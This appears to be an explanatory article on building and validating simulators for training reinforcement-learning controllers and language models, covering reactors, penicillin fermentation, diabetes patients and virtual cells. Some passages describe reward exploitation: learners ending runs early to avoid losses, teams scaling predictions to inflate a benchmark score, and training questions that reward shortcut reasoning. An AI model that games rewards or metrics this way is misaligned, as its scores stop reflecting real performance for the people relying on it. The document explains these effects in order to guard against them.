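Profit rises with temperature across the whole range, and the cost of energy hardly affects it, so the temperature the policy chooses depends on the size of the penalty for exceeding the limit. With a penalty of $1 a minute, holding the reactor at 370 kelvin still earns $6.65, more than staying within the limit. The penalty has to exceed $2.10 a minute before running at 370 kelvin earns less than staying within the limit, and it should be far larger if crossing the limit could damage the vessel.

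Another way to enforce the limit is to end the run when the reactor reaches 355 kelvin. The learner then loses all later rewards, which are worth about $47 at $4.70 a minute, with six-second steps and a discount factor of 0.99. This only works if the rewards are positive. Many control problems use a reward that is never above zero, such as minus the squared distance from a target temperature. Ending the run early then stops the losses, so the learner may learn to drive the reactor to the limit unless the designer adds a large final penalty.

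Some designers leave money out of the reward. Bo and colleagues gave 10,000 points for each step that ended in a *control invariant set* and deducted 1,000 for each that did not. The set contains the states from which some sequence of coolant settings can keep the reactor within its limits indefinitely. This excludes some permitted states. At 354 kelvin and 0.9 moles per litre, for example, the reactor is within its limits, but even with the coldest coolant its temperature is rising by about 100 kelvin a minute and crosses the limit within a second.

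They also used the set to choose where training runs began, because starting from a state that no action can rescue teaches the learner little. When an action took the reactor out of the set, the simulator returned it to its previous state so that the learner could try again. After 10,000 training runs, the policies left the set in 8.4% of test runs on average, compared with 34.3% for policies that trained on the permitted range alone. After 50,000 training runs, the figures were 4.8% and 14.6%. The advantage is large, but results from identical set-ups varied widely. Of the 20 policies that trained with the set, the best failed in 0.02% of its test runs and the worst in 13.9%. The reward also doesn't encourage making more product, so a plant would have to add that incentive.

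Ma and colleagues combined several aims in one reward. One part falls as the logarithm of the bar's average distance from its target temperature rises. Reducing the error from 10 °C to 1 °C raises the reward as much as reducing it from 100 °C to 10 °C, which keeps the learner working on small errors. Another part deducts 5 points for overheating, and a third adds up to 3 points for moving the bar towards the shears. Without the third part, a policy could keep a bar at a perfect temperature and never deliver it. For bars longer than 10 metres, they also recommend a hard limit that switches off a zone's power when the steel gets too hot, whatever the policy has chosen.

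The designer must also choose when to give rewards. A reward at every step gives the learner frequent guidance but may steer it towards an intermediate goal. A single reward at the end can measure the real aim directly, but the learner then has to infer which actions led to it. In the electroplating line, the policy's reward depends on the whole time a part takes, although its decisions affect only a small portion of that time, which May and colleagues consider an obstacle to learning.

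### Speed and surrogate models

Bo and colleagues' training took 2 million steps, which would take 23 days on one processor core if the simulator needed one second per step.

The easiest way to reduce computation is to lengthen the simulator's time step, but the learner can then end up practising on a process that is easier to control than the one the equations describe. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve the balances, assumes that the rates of change stay constant during each step. With six-second steps, a small deviation from 350 kelvin grows about 12-fold a minute instead of 17-fold. With 0.6-second steps, it grows about 16-fold. Solvers that adjust their own step size avoid most of this error with a moderate amount of extra computation.

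When the equations themselves are too slow to solve, engineers can train a *surrogate model*, a fast approximation fitted to the slow simulator's output. They might run the simulator for 50,000 steps, which takes about 14 hours at one second per step, fit a neural network to the results, and use the network for the policy's 2 million training steps. The surrogate inherits the simulator's errors and adds its own. It is reliable only for states and actions like those in the 50,000 steps, so those steps must include the bad decisions that an untrained policy will make.

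Koopman models are surrogates that convert the state into a longer list of numbers, which ideally changes from step to step by a linear rule. A linear rule makes the search in model predictive control much easier, which is useful when the controller must plan many hours ahead. *Leveraging Reinforcement Learning and Koopman Theory for Enhanced Model Predictive Control Performance* (2025) applies the idea to a benchmark stirred tank, first to hold the product concentration steady and then to reduce operating costs as the electricity price varies.

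A controller can use a surrogate while the full simulator still serves as the training environment. In *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models*, reinforcement learning adjusts a Koopman model to improve the control decisions based on it, while the full equations calculate what the reactor does next. Errors in the surrogate then show up as poor control during training. The full equations must be fast enough to run at every training step, so this arrangement speeds up the controller more than the training.

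### Testing the simulator

The first tests need no plant data. The concentration should stay between 0 and 1, a simulated reactor with no A should release no heat, and the steady state should match the one calculated by hand.

Comparing the simulator with plant records is harder for an unstable process. If engineers start the simulated reactor at exactly 350 kelvin and 0.5 moles per litre and hold the coolant at 300 kelvin, the reactor's temperature leaves the 345–355 kelvin range within about three minutes. This happens because of a rounding error in the rate constant k, which is 0.99993 at 350 kelvin instead of exactly 1. A long simulated run would therefore drift away from the plant's record even if the model were almost perfect.

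A fairer test is to restart the simulator from each recorded state, predict the next half-minute and compare the prediction with what happened. Engineers can also run the plant's existing controller in the simulator. The simulated temperature should vary about as much as the real one, and the coolant flow should change about as often. If the simulated plant varies much less, the simulator is missing something, such as a delay or a disturbance in the feed. The plant records used for these comparisons must not be the ones used for calibration, and some should come from start-ups, faults and other abnormal conditions.

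Braun, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2024), in *Architecture of optimized digital twins for AI-based training*, warn that incorrect behaviour in a twin can profoundly affect the system trained in it, and that developers may discover the fault only when that system is in operation. They call for thorough and continuous validation, but concede that it is hard to prove to managers that the investment will pay off.

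### Four industrial environments

The Tennessee Eastman process is the best-known simulated chemical plant. Downs and Vogel of the Eastman Chemical Company published it in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. A reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripping column turn gases into two liquid products. Unreacted gas returns to the start, so a disturbance in one unit can travel through the others and affect it again. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023) uses a revised version with 41 measurements and 12 variables that the controller can change, which makes it much harder to control than a single tank. However, Downs and Vogel altered the chemistry to protect company secrets, so outsiders can't calibrate the simulator against the original plant. A policy trained on it can demonstrate a method, but there is no matching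 real plant to deploy it in. Researchers are still releasing simulators of this kind, including those in plantbench, the software library that accompanies *A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design* (2026).

BOPTEST, a framework for testing building controllers, simulates buildings and their heating, cooling and ventilation equipment in detail. A controller overrides set-points or equipment signals, and the framework scores it on measures such as energy use, cost and occupant discomfort. Weather and occupancy come from data files, so when the policy makes a room uncomfortable, the simulated occupants can't respond by opening a window or switching on a heater, as real occupants might.

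*ChemGymRL* (Beeler, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) simulates a chemistry laboratory with separate benches for reaction, extraction and distillation. On the reaction bench, the policy changes the temperature and volume of a vessel and adds ingredients. It observes the temperature, the pressure and how strongly the mixture absorbs light of different wavelengths, but not the mixture's composition. The simulator calculates the reactions using rate equations, and each action takes less than a millisecond to simulate. The policy receives a reward only at the end, based on the amount of the desired product or its purity.

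In one test, learners had 20 steps to make a requested product from chlorohexanes and sodium. Random actions earned an average reward of about 0.44, and a hand-written recipe earned about 0.62. PPO matched the recipe, but three other standard algorithms mostly did little better than random actions. On the extraction bench, where Beeler and colleagues knew of no best solution, PPO beat a recipe modelled on undergraduate teaching. The simulator requires users to define every possible reaction in advance, so a policy can't discover a new one. Measurements carry no penalty, and Beeler and colleagues say their approximations of solvent behaviour would not suffice for real chemistry.

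The furnace twin comes closest to modelling a particular plant, a forge run by Bharat Forge Kilsta in Karlskoga. The furnace is about 25 metres long, and rollers carry steel bars through it between induction coils. When production stops further down the line, operators move the bars back and forth to keep them warm. Steel in the gaps between coils cools while steel under the coils heats up, which produces stripes that Ahmed and colleagues call zebra patterns. After a restart, some pieces are too hot or too cold to forge and become scrap.

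Ma and colleagues' simulator divides the bar into segments, each with one temperature, and lets no heat pass between them. Ignoring heat flow between segments is probably a minor simplification, because heat spreads only about 5 centimetres through hot steel during a nine-minute stop. Using one temperature per segment may matter more. Induction heats mainly the outside of a bar and pyrometers measure only its surface, so the core could be colder than the simulated temperature. In 1,000 simulated runs with a production stop, about 75% of the pieces left the furnace in the desired range of 1,060 to 1,080 °C. The rest were colder but still met the requirement of at least 1,010 °C, and none overheated. These results do not rule out cold cores, because the simulator cannot represent them.

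## Building simulators of patients, bioreactors and cells

The equations for the cooled reactor came from textbook chemistry, with a few numbers left to measure. Modellers know less about the mechanisms of living things, and how much they know varies widely. A bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow and make a product, obeys the same mass balances as any other tank, so modellers need fitted formulas only for what the cells do. A simulator of a person with diabetes uses a simplified model of the organs, with parameters that differ from person to person. Nobody has a workable set of equations for a whole human cell, so researchers fit models of cells almost entirely to data.

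### Growth in a bioreactor

The usual formula for microbial growth comes from the biologist Jacques Monod. Growth speeds up as sugar becomes more plentiful, but only up to a ceiling:

μ = μmax × S / (Ks + S)

Here μ is the growth rate per hour, S is the sugar concentration, μmax is the ceiling, and Ks is the concentration at which cells grow at half that ceiling. If a tank holding V litres receives F litres of sugar solution an hour, the balances for cells (X), sugar and volume are:

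dX/dt = μX − (F/V) × X

dS/dt = (F/V) × (Sf − S) − μX/Y

dV/dt = F

Sf is the sugar concentration of the feed, and Y is the weight of cells grown per gram of sugar. The F/V terms account for the feed diluting the tank's contents.

In an invented example, μmax is 0.1 per hour, Ks is 0.1 grams per litre, Y is 0.5, and a 1,000-litre tank holds 10 grams of cells per litre. At 0.1 grams of sugar per litre, μ is 0.05 per hour, and the cells consume 1 gram of sugar per litre per hour. The feed must supply about a kilogram of sugar an hour, and twice as much 14 hours later, when the cells have doubled. If the feed stops, the sugar level falls by 90% in about ten minutes. A policy that controls the feed therefore has to handle sugar levels that change within minutes and cells that take most of a day to recover from a mistake.

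Errors in the two growth parameters can offset each other, as errors in k₀ and E/R did for the cooled reactor. Suppose the true μmax and Ks are both 0.2, twice the simulator's values. At 0.005 grams of sugar per litre, the real cells grow only about 2% faster than the simulated ones, because growth at such low concentrations depends almost entirely on the ratio μmax/Ks, which is the same for both. At 10 grams per litre, the real cells grow about twice as fast. If a plant always keeps its culture short of sugar, its records can't reveal the error, but the simulator will underestimate growth when a policy tries richer feeding.

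Monod's formula also treats the culture as a single substance that never changes. Real cells turn genes on and off as conditions change, so their past feeding affects how they respond to the next feed. The mould that makes penicillin grows in filaments that change form during a batch. Goldrick, Lennox and colleagues pointed out in *The development of a simulation to address the real challenges* (2013) that earlier models had ignored these changes.

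### An industrial penicillin simulator

Their later simulator, IndPenSim, represents a 100,000-litre penicillin fermentation. It models the mould's growth, form, penicillin production and degeneration. Its developers built it from the records of a real plant. Goldrick, Duran-Villalobos and colleagues (2019) describe an extended version in *Modern day monitoring and control challenges outlined on an industrial-scale benchmark fermentation*.

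A penicillin batch typically lasts 230 hours. PID controllers regulate temperature and pH. The mould is fed sugar and phenylacetic acid, which it builds into penicillin. Both feeds follow a recipe that operators can adjust, so they are natural choices for a policy to control. Operators aim to keep the acid between 600 and 1,800 milligrams per litre. Too much acid slows the mould's growth, and the simulator can include this effect. Users can also add faults, such as a stirrer that stops or a sensor that gives wrong readings.

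The simulator provides only measurements that a plant could supply. Readings of dissolved oxygen, weight, pH, temperature and exhaust gases arrive every 12 minutes. Laboratory results for penicillin, cell mass, phenylacetic acid, nitrogen and viscosity arrive every 12 hours, with a four-hour delay. The simulator provides no measurement of sugar, even though sugar has a target range of 0.001 to 0.005 grams per litre. Sugar is therefore a *hidden state*, which the policy must infer from other signs, such as how fast the culture uses oxygen.

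Goldrick and colleagues also simulated a Raman spectrometer, an optical instrument that could estimate concentrations continuously. They based its spectra on recordings from a 5-litre fungal fermentation and represented sugar, penicillin and phenylacetic acid as bell-shaped peaks. A real spectrum from a tank 20,000 times larger may be harder to read, so a policy that relies on the simulated instrument could do worse in the plant.

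Yields vary greatly from batch to batch. Over five simulated years, 23 of 129 batches missed the target of 2,000 kilograms. In one year with a fixed recipe and batch length, the 26 batches yielded an average of 2,912 kilograms, give or take 786. If that spread is a standard deviation, a plant would need about 230 batches under the old recipe and 230 under a new policy to detect a 5% improvement with reasonable confidence. At 26 batches a year, each set would take about nine years. The simulator can produce them quickly, but its developers chose the size of its random variations, and if they chose wrongly, a policy would appear more or less reliable than it is.

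In *The development of an industrial-scale fed-batch fermentation simulation*, Goldrick, Ştefan and colleagues validated the original version by running it with the feeds and other settings recorded at the plant during real batches. This tests the simulator's response only to settings that operators chose.

### A simulated person with type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An *artificial pancreas* uses a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control algorithm to deliver insulin automatically. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over years, while too much can cause dangerously low glucose (hypoglycaemia) within hours.

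Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padova (UVA/Padova) built a simulator to test these algorithms, which Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) describe in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*. It divides the body into *compartments*, imaginary pools whose contents mix instantly. Food passes through two stomach compartments, one for solids and one for liquids, and then through the gut into the blood. Insulin from the pump passes through two compartments under the skin before it reaches the blood, so a dose takes time to work. Two more compartments represent insulin in the liver and in the blood plasma. Glucose itself has two compartments, and their balances have this form:

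dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

dGt/dt = −Uid + k₁Gp − k₂Gt

Gp is the glucose in the blood and the tissues that exchange with it quickly, and Gt is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. Glucose enters the blood from the body's own production (EGP), mainly in the liver, and from digestion (Ra). The brain and red blood cells use a constant amount, Uii. The slower tissues take up Uid, which rises with insulin, and the kidneys remove E when glucose exceeds a threshold. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how fast glucose moves between the two compartments.

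Blood glucose readings show only the combined effect of these flows. If glucose falls, the liver may have released less or the muscles may have taken up more, and a model that confuses the two can predict the wrong response to insulin. Visentin's doctoral thesis explains that the modellers fitted the glucose model to data from 204 people for whom they also had estimates of the flows. Those people were healthy, so the modellers still had to adapt the model to diabetes.

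Kovatchev and colleagues' version has 26 parameters that can differ between people. The modellers created 300 virtual subjects (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) by choosing parameter sets that span the range they had observed in people with type 1 diabetes. Based on their carbohydrate ratios, one simulated adult needs about 2.4 units of insulin for a meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate, while another needs 10.9. A policy trained on the average adult could badly overdose the first and underdose the second.

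Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, call virtual patients "synthetic" if all their adjustable parameters come from population distributions. Such patients are not digital twins of particular people. The researchers know of no published simulated trial that used a full digital twin.

The environment also models real pumps and the delays and errors of three commercial sensors. According to *Diabetes Technology*, it simulates a day of automatic control in under two seconds, so 100,000 days would take less than 56 hours on one processor core. Researchers have used it to train policies. For example, *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* tests deep reinforcement learning in it.

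### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing artificial pancreas algorithms before human trials. In April, the FDA permitted a human trial of one algorithm. Kovatchev and colleagues report that the decision relied solely on simulated tests of its safety and effectiveness.

The simulated patients therefore replaced animals, not human volunteers. Kovatchev and colleagues write that simulation is "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials". In accepting the simulator, the FDA did not approve the algorithms that developers test or train in it.

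Later papers describe the scope of the FDA's 2008 decision less precisely. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* refers to preclinical trials of "certain insulin treatments" and gives insulin analogues and glucose sensors as further examples. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* describes the simulator as "approved by the FDA" but runs its own experiments on an open-source Python version. A commercial version has 33 virtual patients instead of 300, according to *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients*. The 2008 decision concerned the universities' own simulator, so it may not apply to other versions.

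Despite its acceptance, the simulator also underestimated how often the most dangerous outcome, hypoglycaemia, occurs. Its developers acknowledge in *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in real patients under automatic control than in simulated ones. They updated the simulator in 2013. A policy trained in the 2008 version would have encountered too few of these episodes and might have learned to give too much insulin.

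The 2008 and 2013 versions also kept each person's response to insulin constant throughout the day, although real insulin sensitivity varies. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Kovatchev and colleagues had left this variation out because nobody had measured it well enough. The 2017 version added it, along with the rise in glucose that many people experience around dawn. A policy trained in the earlier versions could have done well over a single meal but failed over a whole day.

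### What a virtual cell model predicts

A virtual cell model usually represents a cell by its *gene expression*, the amount of RNA it has made from each of its thousands of genes. State, which the non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025, uses the gene expression of a group of untreated cells to predict how a *perturbation*, such as a drug or a change to one gene, will shift that expression.

State has two modules. An optional embedding module converts each cell's gene expression into a shorter list of numbers that is less sensitive to measurement noise, and gives similar cells similar numbers. A transition module then predicts how the perturbation will change the cells. It works on sets of cells rather than one cell at a time, so it can account for differences between cells in a culture, such as their stage of division.

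Arc Institute trained State on nearly 170 million unperturbed cells and more than 100 million perturbed ones, from 70 cell lines. The perturbed cells matter more for training a policy. If two genes are active together in unperturbed cells, either may control the other, or a third gene may control both. If switching off one also turns off the other, the first must influence the second, directly or through other genes.

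Sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a drug. *PerturbDiff* (2026) notes that tests of cell models must therefore compare populations of cells. Suppose a drug raises the average activity of a gene by 50%. The activity may have risen by 50% in every cell, or doubled in half the cells and stayed the same in the rest. In a tumour, the cells that did not respond might be the ones that survive. Measuring many treated cells shows the two groups, but not what the surviving cells were like before treatment.

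State's predictions also leave out much of the cell. The model predicts RNA levels, which don't fully determine how much of each protein a cell contains. It predicts a single shift from before to after a perturbation, so it doesn't show how a cell adapts to repeated doses over several weeks, which a treatment policy would need to account for.

### The dispute over simple baselines

In August 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders published the best-known test of models that predict the effects of gene perturbations, *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They compared seven deep-learning models with much simpler methods. Five of the seven were *foundation models*, which developers train on large general datasets before adapting them to a task.

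They first tested pairs of genes. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs that experimenters had made more active in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simplest serious competitor added up the two separate effects:

prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − untreated level

If a gene's level, on a logarithmic scale, is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after treatment A and 5.5 after treatment B, the additive method sums the two changes and predicts 6.5 after both treatments. Every deep learning model had a substantially larger error over five random splits of the data, even though the additive method used no data on pairs of treatments.

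An additive rule can't predict interactions between genes, such as when two genes cancel each other's effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore tested whether the deep models could find the 5,035 cases, out of 124,000, where the real result clearly differed from the sum of the individual effects. None of the models did better than a method that always predicted no change from untreated cells.

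They then tested single genes that the models had never seen perturbed. No deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average result over all the perturbations in the training data. The best method throughout was a linear model that had learned about the perturbations from experiments on a different cell line. Training on large collections of unperturbed cells helped only slightly. These results support collecting more perturbation data, as Arc Institute is doing, but not the claim that a larger network will make up for a lack of it.

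Other groups found similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of Pfizer reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method beat the best deep models they tested. *Systema* found that averages performed about as well as three established models across ten datasets. Averages do well partly because many perturbations share effects, such as stress or slower division, which an average captures without any information about the particular gene.

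One of the two main replies is that newer models do better. Arc Institute's State was not among the seven models, and the institute says that, to its knowledge, State is the first to beat simple linear baselines consistently. In its own tests on one large drug dataset, State was 50% better than existing models at distinguishing perturbations and twice as accurate at identifying the genes that changed. The other reply is that the usual error measures miss what deep models do well. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites several recent benchmarks in which foundation models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

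Simple methods remained competitive in 2026. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports this result on four datasets, although its task was to predict the effect of a known stimulus on a new group of cells, which is easier than predicting the effect of an unknown stimulus.

### Arc's Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc Institute's first Virtual Cell Challenge publicly tested the models in 2025. The organizers measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after reducing the activity of 300 genes, one at a time. They released some of the results for training and withheld others. More than 300 teams made final submissions.

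*PRiMeFlow* (2026) defines the three scores. The differential expression score measures how many of the genes that really changed were also predicted to change. The perturbation discrimination score measures whether each prediction is closer to the real result for its own gene than to the results for other genes. The mean absolute error is the average size of the prediction errors across all genes.

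Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models had a larger mean absolute error than the baseline. The rules did not penalize scores worse than the baseline, so leading teams ignored this measure and worked on the other two.

Exaggerating a model's predictions can improve its discrimination score. Suppose reducing gene A changes two other genes by +4 and +4, while reducing gene B changes them by +1 and −1. A model predicts +1 and +1 for A. Adding the absolute differences for the two genes gives a distance of 6 from the true result for A and 2 from the true result for B, so the prediction matches the wrong gene. Multiplying the prediction by 5 changes the distances to 2 and 10, so it matches A. Multiplying the original prediction by 20 also gives a correct match, with distances of 32 and 40, even though the average error per gene rises from 3 to 16.

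One team published an analysis of this effect, chose a scaling factor that improved its score, and finished third. Arc Institute replied that the behaviour was not a bug, because the score mainly rewards the right pattern of changes, and that teams still needed real biological signal to do well on differential expression. However, gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that some transformations gave random data better scores than the top models received. The participant lcmchris reported in *virtual cell challenge* that a separate coding error had made the discrimination score ignore the direction of changes until the organizers corrected it.

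The winning entry combined deep learning with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. Its developers said that purely AI-based approaches had not consistently beaten statistical baselines on differential expression or mean absolute error. In *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), the company Turbine recounts that it led for a while with a regression model first described in 1970 and finished 15th. Turbine argues that, with relevant data, models can come close to the reproducibility of laboratory experiments for some effects, but that the contest was too easy to show that they generalize widely.

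Arc Institute has since made the task harder. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) gives teams a list of genes and measurements of untreated cells from six cell lines, but no perturbation results from those lines. Teams must predict what happens when experimenters reduce each gene's activity. The organizers rank teams on six measures to make it harder to win by exploiting one. Final submissions are due on 5 November, and the organizers plan to name the winners later that month. Another benchmark, *VCBench* (2026), lists 26 scores, including three versions of the discrimination score.

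### Predicting an untried action

A model can have a low average error and still be useless for training. Suppose reducing genes A, B and C changes a tumour's growth by −1, −2 and −6. A baseline that always predicts the average, −3, has a mean error of 2. A model that predicts −2, −4 and −12 has a mean error of 3, but it correctly ranks C as the best choice, while a learner trained on the baseline has no reason to prefer any gene. The simple averages in these benchmarks are therefore evidence against the deep models' accuracy, but they can't replace those models as training environments.

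Training depends on predicting the effects of new actions, so telling familiar actions apart is also not enough. *Score Distributions, Not Cells* (2026) warns that near-perfect discrimination shows that a method recognizes the perturbations in a benchmark, not that anyone can predict the effects of new ones.

Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues found the same problem in learned models of glucose in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (2026). They trained neural networks on the records of individual patients, 13 in Manchester and 12 in the OhioT1DM dataset. A plain network had the lowest error when predicting the next reading, at 7.0 and 5.0 milligrams per decilitre in the two groups. But every network did worse at predicting glucose one and two hours ahead than a rule that it would stay at its last value. That rule can't represent insulin, so choosing a simulator by its forecasting error at those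 horizons would have selected one in which treatment had no effect.

They then raised the insulin dose in the models step by step and checked whether the predicted glucose fell. It rose in a version that tracked the insulin and carbohydrate still active in the body but had no rule about their effects. Patients often take insulin when their glucose is high or rising, which can mislead a network just as doctors' choice of drugs can. Adding a training penalty for responses in the wrong direction corrected the error in both groups.

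Ibrahim and colleagues stress that this test checks only the direction of the response, not its size or timing. According to the Manchester patients' recorded treatment settings, one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by about 32 milligrams per decilitre on average, with a range from 14 to 73. A simulator in which one unit lowers glucose by only 10 would pass the test. A policy trained in that simulator would give 8 units to bring a reading of 200 down to 120, while a patient with the average response would need only 2.5. For that patient, the predicted drop from 8 units is 256, which is more than the starting level.

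## Using simulators to score language models

A language model can learn from a simulator whose numbers are wrong, as long as the simulator ranks the answers to a question correctly. This is because the usual training method samples several answers to the same question, scores each in the simulator, and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average.

### Comparing answers in a group

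This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If a model gives several answers with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take the question of whether reducing the activity of one gene will change the activity of another. Suppose a simulator puts the probability of a change at 0.8, so that "yes" earns 0.8 and "no" earns 0.2. The model answers four times:

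| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | +0.45 | +1.73 |
| No | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.58 |
| No | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.58 |
| No | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.26. Training then makes every word of the first answer a little more likely and every word of the other three a little less likely. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages large departures from the original model.

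If all four answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. NVIDIA's *How to Train Scientific Agents with Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends measuring the average and spread of rewards for each task, because the method works well when a model's answers vary and some are correct.

The formula also discards the simulator's confidence. If the simulator's probability had been 0.55, the rewards would be 0.55 and 0.45, but the four advantages would be the same, so a probability near 0.5 changes the model as much as a near certainty does. This happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards, as it often will with yes/no questions.

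Every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so training also reinforces the reasoning that led to a lucky guess. *DC-W2S* (2026) warns that a model trained only on outcomes can reach correct answers through flawed logic. The paper trains a separate model to score the individual steps of biological reasoning. Because experts rarely have time to check such steps, this second model has to learn from unreliable labels.

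### rbio1 and its small verifier

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative announced the language model rbio1 in 2025. Istrate, Milletari and colleagues' paper, *rbio1*, describes two ways to score the model's answers. In *hard verification*, an answer earns 1 if it agrees with a laboratory result and 0 if it doesn't. In *soft verification*, the reward is a fallible model's estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

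One training question is whether reducing the activity of the gene AARS (a *knockdown*) in HepG2 cells, which come from a human liver tumour, is likely to change the expression of the gene ATAD2B. The training questions come from PerturbQA, a benchmark introduced in *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (2025). PerturbQA turns the results of knockdown experiments in four human cell lines into plain-language questions.

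The main soft verifier was a neural network with two layers and 64 hidden units. Istrate and colleagues trained it on experiments in three of the cell lines and used its predictions for the fourth as rewards. Those rewards could hardly have reflected effects that occur only in the fourth line. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' results suggest that many effects recur across cell lines, so the approach can still work.

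This network is a small predictor that takes a question about two genes and returns one probability. It does not simulate what happens inside the cell, although the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Reasoning with cells* describes the language model as "trained on virtual cell simulations". The announcement also names a larger cell model, TranscriptFormer, as a teacher. TranscriptFormer supplied information about which genes tend to be active together. This reportedly improved the answers to knockdown questions, but the announcement gives no figures.

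The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters. It generated four answers to each question and trained for 100,000 steps, which took ten days on eight graphics processors. The reward included extra points for using the required format and naming the genes, but the verifier's probability counted double.

The next table converts the published rates into results for 1,000 test questions. The published scores imply that about 139 of these have the answer "yes". Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, so guessing scores about 0.5.

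| Model | Balanced accuracy | Real effects found (of 139) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 0.52 | 74 | 418 |
| GEARS, a specialized predictor | 0.59 | 25 | 3 |
| SUMMER, a language model with access to experiments and gene databases | 0.80 | 87 | 24 |
| rbio1, trained on the network's predictions | 0.86 | 112 | 84 |
| rbio1, trained on experiments | 0.88 | 115 | 53 |

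Soft verification turned a model that was barely better than guessing into a useful one. The version trained on experiments found almost the same number of real effects with far fewer false alarms. An instruction to reason step by step raised both versions to 121 real effects, with 81 false alarms for the soft version and 49 for the version trained on experiments. The announcement's claim that the two versions match when they reason this way is true of the real effects they find, but a laboratory that followed up every "yes" would waste many more experiments with the soft version.

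The experimental version had one advantage in this comparison because it was trained on data from all four cell lines. Istrate and colleagues also trained a version on experiments from three lines and tested it on the fourth. Soft-verified models roughly matched that version on a combined measure of false alarms and missed effects, and had higher balanced accuracy because they found more real effects. Soft verification therefore seems most useful for untested cell types. It still depends on experiments, since the verifier was trained on data from the other three lines.

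### Owkin's gene-network puzzles

In rbio1, the questions are about real cells and the rewards are uncertain. Owkin, a company that develops AI for drug discovery, instead invented gene networks, so it knew every answer exactly. Owkin's *Teaching AI with reinforcement learning in a "biology video game"* (2026) describes 20,000 puzzles based on these networks.

To make a puzzle, a program generates a network of genes that activate or inhibit one another and runs it until the genes' activity settles. It then changes the strength of one connection and runs the network until it settles again. The language model receives the original connections and the change in each gene's activity, and must identify which connection the program changed.

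In the easier puzzles, the gene directly affected by the altered connection changes the most. In the harder ones, the effect grows as it spreads, so a gene further along changes more. In Owkin's example, the program altered the connection from gene 3 to gene 4, but gene 1 changed the most, dropping 20.5%. The untrained model typically chose gene 1.

After training, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the harder puzzles, which test these propagated effects, rose from about 10% to 29%, while its accuracy on the easier puzzles stayed the same. Its average reward reached 3.4 out of 5, about the same as GPT-5.1 without special training, while a Gemini model scored about 4.0. Owkin reported these figures in its own blog post.

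All these results come from synthetic networks. The model also received a complete, correct map of each network, but Owkin acknowledges that real gene networks are notoriously difficult to reconstruct. Anyone with the simulator could solve a puzzle by altering each connection in turn and comparing the results, so the training is worthwhile only if the skill carries over to real data. Owkin plans to apply it to patient data.

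### Physics simulators as answer keys

*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training a language model with a simulator helps it answer questions written by people. The researchers' program assembles random arrangements of pulleys, blocks, springs and other objects in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It records how the objects move and turns the records into questions, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. The model is rewarded for answers within 5% of the simulated value.

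After this training, five Qwen models scored between 4 and 8 percentage points higher on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. The smallest model rose from 5.7% to 13.2% and the strongest from 35.6% to 40.0%. These gains amount to between three and six more correct answers per model, so comparisons between individual models are uncertain. The improvement across all five is better evidence that the training helped.

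Some of the gain probably comes from better calculation, not from physics. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the smallest model on ordinary mathematics problems, its score on the same test rose to 10.0%, an increase more than half as large as the original gain.

The choice of questions also mattered. Some questions can be answered correctly with a shortcut, such as treating two moving blocks as one. To find these questions, the program removes parts of each arrangement or glues them together, then reruns the simulation. If the answer stays the same, it discards the question. This filter removed about 15% of the questions, and without it the smallest model reached only 7.1%. The simulator's answers were equally accurate with and without the filter, so an accurate verifier is not enough if the questions reward bad reasoning.

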